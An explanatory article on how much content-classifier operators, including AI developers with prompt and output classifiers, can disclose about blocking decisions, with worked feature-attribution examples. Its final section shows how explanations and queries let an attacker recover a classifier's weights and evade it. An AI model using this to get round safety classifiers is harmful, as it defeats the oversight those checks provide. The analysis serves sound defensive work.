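# Disclosing explanations from content classifiers without enabling evasion

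## What is a content classifier, and why would its reasons help someone evade it?

A content classifier is a model that scores content for a category such as spam, hate speech or dangerous requests. Email providers, social platforms and AI developers use these scores to decide what to deliver, remove or refuse. People often want to know why a classifier stopped their message, and the organisation that runs the classifier (the operator) has to decide how much to tell them. An explanation can help someone correct a mistake, but the same explanation can help someone else get prohibited content past the classifier.

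Suppose a plumber emails a customer an invoice with a payment link, and the customer's mail provider blocks it as spam. The plumber tells the provider's support desk that the invoice was genuine, and asks what was wrong with it and how to fix it. The same day, the same filter blocks a scammer's fake invoice, and he sends support the same appeal. Suppose support tells them both that the filter blocked their emails because the payment links were shortened. The plumber uses the full web address instead, and her next invoice arrives. The scammer changes his link too, and his next fake invoice also arrives.

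Mail administrators are often in the plumber's position. Bjoern (2024), writing on a mailing list for network operators, described trying to find out why Outlook was junking his mail. Support first asked him to prove that he had not used his server's network address before. After he sent the proof, support blamed forwarded spam and eventually told him they had "no liberty to discuss the source of the block". Spam Resource's *Why does Microsoft hate you?* (2021) reproduces the stock reply that blocked senders usually get. In it, Microsoft says that its filter weighs words and other characteristics of each email, but that "it is not possible for us to offer specific advice" because the filter is proprietary and keeps changing. Microsoft's *A quick overview of Outlook.com Hotmail sender support* gives another reason, mentioning an overwhelming volume of requests and "lots of spammers that try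 to game the support process".

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The classifier gives each piece of content x a numerical score f(x). The operator chooses a threshold t and acts on content that scores above it. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the decision changes. If the score varies smoothly, these are the inputs where f(x) = t. Evasion means changing prohibited content so that it crosses to the permitted side of the boundary but remains prohibited.

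SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, is simple enough to work through by hand. It runs a long list of tests on each email and adds up points for every test that matches:

score(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x)

Here rⱼ(x) is 1 if test j matches and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the number of points for that test. Apache SpamAssassin's manual, *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, gives one sample test that matches emails claiming compliance with "senate bill 1618" and another that matches sender addresses mixing digits with letters. Each counts for 1 point, the default for a test with no assigned value. An email that matches both has 2 points and passes, since the default threshold is 5. If it also contains a malicious Office macro, which adds 5 points in the manual's example, the total is 7 and the filter marks the email as spam.

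The same manual calls a threshold of 5 "quite aggressive". It suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider and advises against deleting anything that scores below 15. The worry is false positives, meaning permitted content that the classifier acts on. A higher threshold produces fewer of them and more false negatives, which are prohibited items that get through. Where an operator sets the threshold depends on which error it minds more. Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more, according to internal documents that Reuters described in November 2025, in an article carried by The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Likely scammers below that line pay higher ad rates instead. (The score there belongs to an advertiser rather than to a single ad, and a Meta spokesman told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view.)

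Most current classifiers learn from labelled examples and have no list of points to read off. They often learn a stand-in for what the rule prohibits. For example, mail providers forbid fraud, which a filter cannot observe, so the filter may learn to flag shortened links, which are allowed but common in fraudulent mail. A reason can help an evader when it names only the stand-in, because a sender who is told about the shortened links can remove that evidence and still send the fraud. A reason that names the violation itself doesn't have this problem. If a platform bans the publication of private phone numbers and tells a user that her post contains one, she can make the post comply by deleting the number.

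Stand-ins also cause many of the errors that honest people complain about. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries built from four datasets. The services often relied on terms for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged both slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed and counter-speech, which challenges hateful posts and often repeats their vocabulary. They also missed hate speech that relied on insinuation instead of slurs or group names. Knowing this would help someone whose counter-speech keeps getting removed, but it would also help someone who wants to post hate speech without being flagged.

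### Where classifiers run

Spam filters are the oldest familiar content classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues note that software makes most moderation decisions on social platforms, in part or in full. Smaller sites can buy automated moderation from a service.

AI developers also run classifiers on the prompts users send and the text their models produce. OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation describes a free service that scores text and images in 13 categories and can score a model's input and output in the same request. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and leaves the blocking to them. The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documentation can themselves block a request to a Claude model before it produces any output, or stop the output partway. Anthropic warns that benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-science work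 can trigger them, so a security researcher can end up in much the same position as the plumber.

### Levels of disclosure

An operator has many choices between silence and full disclosure. For the blocked invoice they might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Level | What the sender receives |
|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing; the invoice lands in a junk folder or vanishes |
| Notice of the decision | "We blocked your message." |
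| Reason code | A fixed label, such as "suspected payment fraud" |
| Score | 0.91 for payment fraud |
| Written rationale | "The message asks for urgent payment through a link that hides its destination." |
| Feature attribution | A share of the score for each feature: shortened link +0.40, the word "urgent" +0.15, earlier correspondence −0.05 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A nearby message that would have passed: the same invoice with the full web address |
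| Raw gradient | For every input, the rate at which the score changes as that input changes |

The gradient consists of the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each number in the classifier's input. For text, those numbers encode the words, so a program can use a gradient much more easily than a lay reader can interpret it. Attributions are easier to read, and Shapley values are among the best-known ways to compute them.

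Most of these levels exist in live services. Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source, reports that until 11 June 2026 a classifier in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 weakened the answers to flagged queries without telling the developer, which is the "no notice" level. Gmail, by contrast, notifies the sender. The bounce message in Inventive HQ's *Gmail "Message blocked" 550-5.7.1* states that Google's system found the email to be "likely unsolicited mail", but not what in the email led to that finding. Google's *Gmail SMTP errors and codes* lists the fixed codes that accompany such bounces. One marker shows that a custom rule written by the receiving organisation's administrator caused the error, so the sender at least knows whom to ask.

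Anthropic returns a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", with a sentence of explanation. In its sample, the explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm", which has the form of a rationale but adds almost nothing to the category. OpenAI also returns scores. In its worked example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. The reply does not include the thresholds. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one participant asks for them because developers otherwise have to guess. By default, SpamAssassin writes the score, the threshold and the name of every test that matched into the email's headers. This gives most of a feature attribution to the email's recipient, but not to its sender.

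An evader should learn more from a score than from a notice. If the scammer edits his invoice and it is rejected again, he learns from the notice only that the edit was not enough. If he can see that the score fell from 0.91 to 0.74, he learns that the edit helped. An attribution suggests where to edit, and a counterfactual gives him a version that passes.

The table's order is still only a rough guide, because a precise score can reveal more than a vague rationale, and a rationale that quotes the decisive phrase can reveal more than a coarse attribution. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies that used explanations to copy models or uncover private data, and concluded that no family of explanations is uniformly unsafe. The danger depended on which signal leaked, how the attacker obtained it, what the attacker wanted and what the attacker already knew.

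### Who receives the reason

A moderator, who reviews flagged items for the operator, needs to see quickly what in an item led to the flag, and may have to defend the outcome later. In *Cross-National Information Attacks*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that users frequently contest warnings and account restrictions, and that moderators struggle to justify them without evidence. Their classifier, which looks for foreign influence accounts in South Korean news comments, highlights the phrases that support each label. Separate components learn to produce these highlights from annotated examples, so the highlights show what an annotator would probably have pointed to, which may differ from what drove the decision. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the decision.

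Engineers need faithfulness more because they want to find out why the classifier fails and fix it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, applies two attribution methods to a toxicity classifier's false positives and false negatives. A single case is of limited use to engineers, who look for the same wrong feature across many cases.

A developer who uses someone else's moderation service has to turn its scores into decisions. In the forum thread, a developer asks whether to let through an image that the service flagged with a score under 50%, and whether a 50% score for sexual content means pornography or a short skirt. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give better guidance on choosing thresholds. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) helps somewhat by giving a measure of accuracy for each category. The measure summarises, over all possible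 thresholds, what share of flagged items are real violations and what share of violations the classifier catches. It runs from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. Developers can use these figures to judge which scores deserve less trust, and publishing them reveals nothing about any particular message.

The affected user mostly wants to know which rule the operator applied, what it was applied to, and how to correct or contest the result, and rarely needs a gradient. Auditors and regulators want to know how often the classifier errs and on whose speech. Some laws require platforms to give reasons to users or data to auditors and regulators. Without that data, an auditor has to send queries and count the answers, as Hartmann and colleagues did.

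### What the attacker can do

The attacker considered here is an outsider with ordinary access to the service. He can send it content, see its replies, and open another account if the operator closes his. He also has data similar to what the classifier handles, even if it is only his own archive of blocked and delivered spam. He does not have the classifier's parameters or its training data.

Security researchers often call such an attacker "black-box", but Oksuz and colleagues object that the term is too broad. A service that returns only a yes or no and one that returns full gradients both keep their parameters secret, yet they give an attacker very different information. Oksuz and colleagues therefore describe a threat by separately specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, access to predictions, means of obtaining explanations, other data, and query limit. Their review doesn't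 cover evasion, but the same distinctions apply to it.

How he gets hold of explanations deserves some care, because the service need not send him one. He may compute an attribution himself from ordinary decisions or scores, which makes it an attacker-derived explanation. Or he may read one that the service sent to somebody else, if the plumber posts hers on a trade forum. The fair measure of what a release adds is the marginal leakage:

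marginal leakage = attacker's success with the explanation − same attacker's success without it

The attacker's other knowledge and his number of queries have to stay the same on both sides of the subtraction.

Attackers also differ in their goals. Evasion means getting prohibited content past the classifier. Gaming is broader and includes any strategic change that wins an undeserved favourable decision. Spammers who manipulate Microsoft's support desk to get unblocked are gaming the process, regardless of what their next email contains. Model extraction means using the classifier's answers to queries to build a copy of it, called a surrogate. The surrogate may be valuable in itself or help with evasion later, since an attacker can test changes on it without the operator seeing the attempts.

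An operator can mostly identify moderators and engineers by their staff logins. With people outside the organisation, the operator sees an account, some content and a request, and often cannot tell an honest recipient from an evader. For example, an auditor who sends thousands of test messages looks much like someone extracting the model. It is hard to prove good character, and doing so may not help, as Bjoern found.

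Anthropic's billing rules are one way to work around this uncertainty. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get past its safeguards, the company charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model produces any output. Honest customers can be charged too, so as of September 2026 Anthropic limits the charge to three categories, including biology, in which it measures few false positives. Cybersecurity is not one of the three, so neither researchers nor attackers pay when a cybersecurity request is refused before any output.

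## How is a feature attribution computed for a single decision?

A feature attribution divides the score of one piece of content among its features. The simplest approach is to remove a feature and see how much the score falls, but the size of the fall usually depends on the other features present. A link may matter much more in an email from a stranger who wants money than in one from an old customer. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they handle this dependence.

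Take a scam filter that looks at only three things: whether a message contains a link (L), whether it comes from a new account (N), and whether it contains a payment word such as "invoice" (P). With invented numbers, it gives these scores:

| Features present | None | L | N | P | L, N | L, P | N, P | L, N, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

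The blocked message has all three features and scores 0.90. A message with none of them scores 0.10, so the attribution has to account for a difference of 0.80. Adding the link to a message with no other feature raises the score by 0.20, while adding it to a message that already has the other two raises it by 0.60. Both numbers correctly measure the link's effect, so the attribution method needs a rule to turn them into one share.

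### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among the players of a game. In an attribution, the features are the players and the score is the winnings. The rule builds the message one feature at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each feature adds to the score when it arrives. Three features have six orders:

| Order of arrival | L adds | N adds | P adds |
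|---|---|---|---|
| L, N, P | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| L, P, N | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| N, L, P | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| N, P, L | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P, L, N | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| P, N, L | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.383** | **0.183** | **0.233** |

The averages are the Shapley values. Each row adds up to 0.80, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

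φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S that does not contain i

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and n is the number of features. S is a set of other features, |S| is how many it contains, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The square bracket is therefore what feature i adds to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. (The sign k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1.)

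With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. So:

φ(L) = 1/3 × (0.30 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.50 − 0.20) + 1/6 × (0.60 − 0.20) + 1/3 × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.383

φ(N) = 1/3 × (0.20 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.50 − 0.30) + 1/6 × (0.30 − 0.20) + 1/3 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.183

φ(P) = 1/3 × (0.20 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.60 − 0.30) + 1/6 × (0.30 − 0.20) + 1/3 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.233

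The case for this formula is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Efficiency means the values add up to the difference between the full score and the score with nothing present. Symmetry means two features get the same value if they add the same amount to every set. The null-player axiom means a feature that never changes the score gets zero. Linearity means that if an operator averages the scores of two classifiers, the attributions for the combined classifier are the averages of the two classifiers' attributions.

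Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values applied to a model's predictions. They derived the same formula from slightly different conditions. One of these, consistency, is easy to defend to a user. It requires that if the classifier changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set of other features as it did before, that feature's value must not fall.

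Removing one feature at a time from the full message fails the efficiency test. It attributes 0.60 to the link, 0.30 to the new account and 0.40 to the payment word, a total of 1.30, but there is only 0.80 to explain. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which two features raise the score by 1 together but not at all separately. Removing either one eliminates the whole increase, so each gets full credit. The Shapley value gives each half the credit.

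Even correct Shapley values divide up the score rather than explain the decision. Suppose the scam filter blocks anything above 0.55. A message with a link and a payment word scores 0.60 without the new account, so the filter would still block it if the sender waited for her account to age. Yet the new account gets a Shapley value of 0.183. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) works instead from the smallest sets of features that guarantee a decision however the other features change. It cites a finding by Huang and Marques-Silva that SHAP can give positive scores to features that belong to no such set.

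### What "absent" means

To compute v(S), someone has to decide what the message looks like without the features outside S. For text, the most obvious of several methods is to delete a word, but this can leave a broken sentence unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Masking replaces the word with a placeholder, which keeps the other words in position.

Another option is to replace the word with a plausible alternative. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attributions, recommends alternatives that fit the context. In its example, Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, becomes Sarah, a doctor in Seattle. The attribution for "lawyer" then measures the effect of writing "lawyer" instead of "doctor", and leaves out any effect of mentioning a profession at all.

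The remaining option is to replace the missing feature with values from many other messages and average the scores. The replacement is called the baseline, and a different baseline can give a different attribution for the same message and classifier.

The scam example shows this with the scores already given. Suppose the operator compares the message with mail from new accounts instead of established ones. Removing the new account now changes nothing, because the account that replaces it is also new, so N gets zero. The comparison starts from 0.20, the score for a new account alone, and the other two features share the remaining 0.70. The link gets the average of 0.50 − 0.20 and 0.90 − 0.30, which is 0.45. The payment word gets the average of 0.30 − 0.20 and 0.90 − 0.50, which is 0.25. If half of the background accounts are new and half are established, each feature's value is halfway between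 its values under the two baselines.

| Baseline account | L | N | P | Total to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 0.383 | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.80 |
| Half established, half new | 0.417 | 0.092 | 0.242 | 0.75 |
| New | 0.450 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.70 |

All three rows are correct, but a sender who sees only the last could easily conclude that the filter doesn't use the age of her account. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a baseline has to be a possible input, so the value that stands for "missing" may also be a real value. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator also states the baseline.

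Averaging over background data also requires choosing which messages to draw from. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score given the features in S, which strictly means filling in the missing features only from messages that share those in S. Few messages share an arbitrary set of words, so in practice people often treat the features as independent and draw from all the background data.

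The difference matters when features often occur together. Suppose payment words usually come with links, and the filter ignores payment words. Under the strict definition, a payment word gets some of the credit because it makes a link more likely, which raises the expected score. If the operator treats the features as independent, the word gets none. An engineer who wants to know what the filter uses will prefer the second result, but computing it requires scoring mixtures of words that nobody would write.

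### The cost, and how to reduce it

A message with n features has 2ⁿ subsets, so three features give eight subsets and 50 give about 10¹⁵. Scoring all 10¹⁵ at a thousand per second would take roughly 36,000 years for a single explanation. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast for every classifier as the number of features grows. With language models, each score also takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) identifies the number of model evaluations as the main bottleneck in computing Shapley values for text classifiers.

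The usual remedy is to sample orders, most simply by drawing a few at random and averaging what each feature adds. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used sampling on language models that classified financial records with 21 features. The software went through each order forwards and then backwards, which took about 42 evaluations, so a budget of 200 allowed only four orders out of about 5 × 10¹⁹. Going both ways narrows the range of possible results. In the scam example, four orders picked at random could give the link a value anywhere from 0.275 to 0.475, while any order paired with its reverse gives 0.35 or 0.40. Four orders may not work as well with 21 features, so an operator would need to check how much the values change from one run to the next.

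KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, samples subsets instead of orders and estimates all the values together:

1. Choose subsets of the message's features and get the classifier's score for each.
2. Give each subset the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)], where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size.
3. Fit a linear formula to the scores, consisting of a starting value plus one number for each feature present. The formula has to match the scores of the empty and the full message exactly, and elsewhere it minimises the weighted squared error.

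The fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values if the fit includes every subset, and estimates of them if it includes only a sample. The weights favour subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. For 50 words, a subset with one word or 49 words has a weight of 0.02, while a subset with 25 words has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

In the scam example, all six subsets between empty and full have the same weight, 1/3. For each feature, the fit averages what the feature adds to the empty message and what it adds to the other two features. The averages are 0.40 for the link, 0.20 for the new account and 0.25 for the payment word, or 0.85 in total. The total has to be 0.80, so the fit subtracts about 0.017 from each, which leaves 0.383, 0.183 and 0.233.

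Grouping words reduces the number of features, so an operator that splits a 50-word message into five phrases needs only 32 scores. *Shapley in Context* (2026) does this with the risk sections of American companies' annual reports, which average about 13.5 pages under five headings. It treats the text under each heading as one feature, so a language model scores about 32 versions. The reader learns which heading raised the risk score but not which sentence.

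Grouping can also change the values of features outside the group. If the scam filter's operator combines the new account and the payment word into one feature, the pair gets 0.40 and the link gets 0.40. When the two were scored separately, their values added up to 0.417 and the link got 0.383.

Naudot and colleagues tested another shortcut, which computes Shapley values inside a small window of neighbouring features while keeping all other features present, then moves the window along. For ten features, the plain formula needs 10,240 evaluations. Storing and reusing each score reduces this to 1,024, and using a window of three features reduces it to 64. However, the windowed values may not add up to the same total as the exact Shapley values. For L, N and P, a window of two gives 0.50, 0.225 and 0.35, which total 1.075 instead of 0.80.

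They tried these versions on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to name a disease from a list of symptoms. They removed symptoms and measured how much the answer changed. Attributions from the window were more stable than those from removing one symptom at a time, but less stable than those from the stored-score version. Running time grew roughly linearly with the number of symptoms for the window and exponentially for the full calculation. The timings cover only four to ten symptoms, with two runs each, so they are a weak test of the theory.

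Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. The formula uses the score of most subsets more than once, so if a score changes between uses, the attributions no longer add up to the difference they should explain. Storing and reusing the first answer fixes the sum, but Naudot and colleagues warn that users may then think the model is more predictable than it is. This problem affects operators who ask a language model to write a verdict, but not those whose classifier always returns the same score for the same text.

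An operator can also train a second model to predict the attributions directly from the text. The operator first has to compute attributions for a set of training messages in the usual way, but after that the classifier runs only once on each new message, to score it. This could suit a platform that explains thousands of decisions a day, though the attributions it releases would be predictions, with errors of their own.

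### When exact values are cheap

Some classifiers have a structure that makes sampling unnecessary. For a linear classifier with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the attribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where wᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is its value in this message and E[xᵢ] is its average in the background data. This formula applies to SpamAssassin because its score is linear. If 30% of background mail matches a one-point test, an email that matches gets 0.7 from that test and an email that doesn't gets −0.3. If the baseline is an email that matches no tests, the attribution of each test an email matches is the number of points for that test.

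Decision trees are the other case where Shapley values are easy to compute. A tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an account is less than a week old, that ends in a number. Many classifiers add up the numbers from hundreds of trees. By linearity, an operator can compute the Shapley values for each tree separately and add them. Any feature that a tree doesn't test is a null player and gets zero for that tree. The operator therefore has to evaluate at most 2⁶ = 64 subsets for a tree that tests six features, even if the message has a thousand features, and at most 32,000 for 500 such trees.

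*Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists a version of SHAP for each of these structures: LinearSHAP for linear models, TreeSHAP for trees and DeepSHAP for neural networks. DeepSHAP is an approximation. TreeSHAP's values are exact only for a particular baseline, and if the classifier converts the trees' total into a probability, they add up to the total before the conversion. Trees work well with account properties and counts of links, but classifying sentences by their meaning is usually done with a neural network, for which no method is as convenient.

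### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is slightly older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier that returns a score. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text with randomly chosen words deleted.
2. Get the classifier's score for each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its similarity to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
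4. Select at most K words that predict the scores well, and fit a linear formula to those words.

LIME returns a short list of words with weights and nothing for the words it leaves out, whereas SHAP gives every feature a value. LIME's weights don't have to add up to the score. If, for simplicity, all eight versions of the scam message count equally, an ordinary linear fit gives 0.375 for the link, 0.175 for the new account and 0.225 for the payment word. The fitted formula predicts 0.775 for the full message, but the classifier scores it 0.90. With K set to 1, the sender would see only the link.

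Lundberg and Lee traced the difference to LIME's weighting, which its designers chose by judgement. KernelSHAP is essentially LIME with different weights and a requirement that the fit match the full score. But LIME is flexible and needs fairly little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies to explain a classifier made of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

A short list of influential words can be enough to expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The words LIME listed for one decision included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

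LIME and KernelSHAP need only scores, so an attacker can use either one to produce an attacker-derived explanation.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients uses the internals of a neural network, which first turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in those numbers. The gradient computed at the message itself can mislead, because if the filter is already as certain as it can be, a tiny change doesn't affect the score, and the gradient is zero even for the word that made the filter certain.

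Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around this by following the score all the way from a baseline to the message. For each number xᵢ in the input, with baseline value x′ᵢ, the attribution is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the message. In practice, a program takes evenly spaced points along the straight line between the two, computes the gradient at each, averages them, and multiplies by the distance travelled. It then adds up the results for all the numbers in a token's embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5%, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. The cost doesn't double with every extra word, as it does for exact Shapley values.

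Integrated Gradients attributions, like Shapley values, add up to the difference between the message's score and the baseline's score. But Integrated Gradients moves all the words from the baseline to their actual values together, while a Shapley value averages over the orders in which the words could be added one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues show the difference with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a filter scores a message by the smaller of its link count and its payment-word count, and a message has one link and three payment words. As both counts rise together from zero, the link count is always smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives links all the credit. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because neither raises the score until the other is present.

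Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective". Like the Shapley value, their method is the only one that satisfies its own set of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs of this uniqueness assume a particular class of methods and a particular path, so the method still depends on assumptions. An operator still has to choose between the two methods.

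It also has to choose a baseline, and researchers disagree about the best one for text. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros. No word has that embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small values. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) recommends the mask token, which some language models learn to fill in during training. It argues that the padding token, which only fills empty space, could happen to lie close to a real word. A good baseline should score near zero, and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured 0.07 for the mask and 1.12 for padding at a length of 100 tokens.

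Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, reached the opposite conclusion about the mask. They used a model based on RoBERTa, a widely used language model, that scores how strongly a text expresses goals and the ability to reach them. For each baseline, they removed the words with the largest attributions and measured how much the score changed. The mask did worst, and the zero, padding and average embeddings did about equally well. The researchers chose zero, which also gave the baseline itself a low score. However, the differences were small, and the test removes words, so it raises the same problem of what "absent" means.

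Choosing a baseline is harder for models that write text one token at a time, as chatbots do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for its own model, which encountered that token constantly in training, but notes that models that generate text one token at a time never learn to treat any token as missing information. Zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to these models. An operator that builds a content classifier on such a model has no standard baseline and will have to compare several.

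Operators also process attributions before showing them. Aghababaei and colleagues add up the values for the pieces of split words and combine phrases such as "are not lazy", so that the negation stays with the word it negates. They also set the value of any word that counts against the overall verdict to zero and hide words with below-average values. These steps make the result easier to read, but in a moderation notice they would hide whatever counted in the sender's favour, and the values shown would no longer add up to the score.

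### Attributions for moderation decisions

*Beyond Accuracy*, by Trishita Dhara and Siddhesh Sheth, compares SHAP and Integrated Gradients on a moderation task. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on 20,000 news-site comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 94% of the time, but about 92% of the test comments were harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been almost as accurate. The RoBERTa classifier caught 196 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

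SHAP tended to give most of the weight to a few explicit words. In a correctly flagged comment, these were insults, a convincing reason for the flag. In false positives, SHAP sometimes pointed to a single swear word or political term that wasn't toxic in context. Integrated Gradients spread the weight across more words. For one harmless comment, its top words included "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195), "to" (0.165) and "http" (0.087), which few users would recognise as a reason for the decision.

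The contrast is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *Beyond Accuracy* relies on hand-picked examples and doesn't measure which method better describes what the classifier used. It also doesn't state the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which could account for some of the spread. Still, two standard methods can give a platform quite different reasons for decisions by the same classifier.

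Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, used Shapley values to look for patterns across many decisions. They collected English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that had been censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia, and trained classifiers to predict where each tweet was censored. The best classifiers scored about 93 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They then used one of these classifiers to compute Shapley values for the words in the tweets, and listed the 20 most influential names and terms for each country.

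Some entries matched public events. The hearings on Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court appeared in the German and French lists for 2018, and the controversial television series *After Daesh* appeared in the Turkish list for 2017. The Russian list mixed religion and politics with what looked like gambling spam. The Indian list contained many references to "MSG", a religious group. The researchers say these are easy to mistake for spam without local knowledge.

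These values explain the researchers' classifier, which learned to imitate decisions that governments and Twitter had made. A name that was common in censored tweets can help the classifier predict censorship, even if nobody removed a tweet because of that name. Yadav and colleagues also counted influential words by year and linked the peaks to political events, but they acknowledge that the count rises with the number of posts, so a peak may only mean there were more tweets. The lists pool thousands of tweets, so a user in Turkey could learn which topics were risky in 2017 but not why his own tweet disappeared.

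## What does an attribution reveal about the decision boundary?

How much an attribution reveals depends mostly on the kind of classifier. If the classifier is linear, one explanation can reveal every weight and therefore the whole decision boundary. If its features interact, correct attributions can still mislead a sender about the effect of removing a word.

### Linear classifiers

Take a classifier that checks a message for three features, a, b and c, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

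score = −2 + 3a + b + 0.5c

The classifier blocks any message that scores above 0. In the background data, 20% of messages have feature a, 50% have b and 40% have c, so the averages are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. A message with all three features scores 2.5. If the features are independent, each feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

| Feature | Weight | Value minus average | Attribution |
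|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A recipient who knows the averages can run this calculation backwards. He divides 2.4 by 0.8, 0.5 by 0.5 and 0.3 by 0.6 to get the weights 3, 1 and 0.5. If the notice also includes the score, he can work out the constant: 2.5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 = −2. Without the score, he knows how much each feature counts but not how large their total must be for a message to be blocked.

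Hiding the averages doesn't help much. For a message with none of the features, the attributions are −0.6, −0.5 and −0.2. Subtracting these from the first set gives 3, 1 and 0.5, so two explanations are enough for someone who doesn't know the averages.

As the empty message shows, attributions also reveal the weights of absent features. If a linear filter uses a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a complete list of Shapley values for one email would reveal up to 10,000 weights, mostly for words the sender never wrote. An operator can avoid this by showing attributions only for words in the message.

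An attacker who sees only scores needs four queries to recover this classifier. The empty message scores −2, and messages with only a, only b or only c score 1, −1 and −1.5. Subtracting the empty message's score from each of the other three gives the weights. In general, n features take n + 1 queries, so the explanation saves the attacker three queries here and 10,000 on the larger filter.

Yes-or-no answers reveal less than attributions do. This classifier blocks all four combinations that include a and allows the other four. An attacker who tried all eight could not tell that b counts for twice as much as c, but he may not need to, since he would know that a decides every case.

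He can learn more if features, such as the share of a message in capital letters, can take intermediate values. He can change one feature at a time and watch for the decision to switch. Each answer halves the range in which the boundary might lie, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that an attacker can approximate the weights of a linear classifier in this setting with a polynomial number of yes-or-no answers, so the number needed doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, describe this number as growing only with the logarithm of the precision wanted, plus a term for how widely the weights can vary in size.

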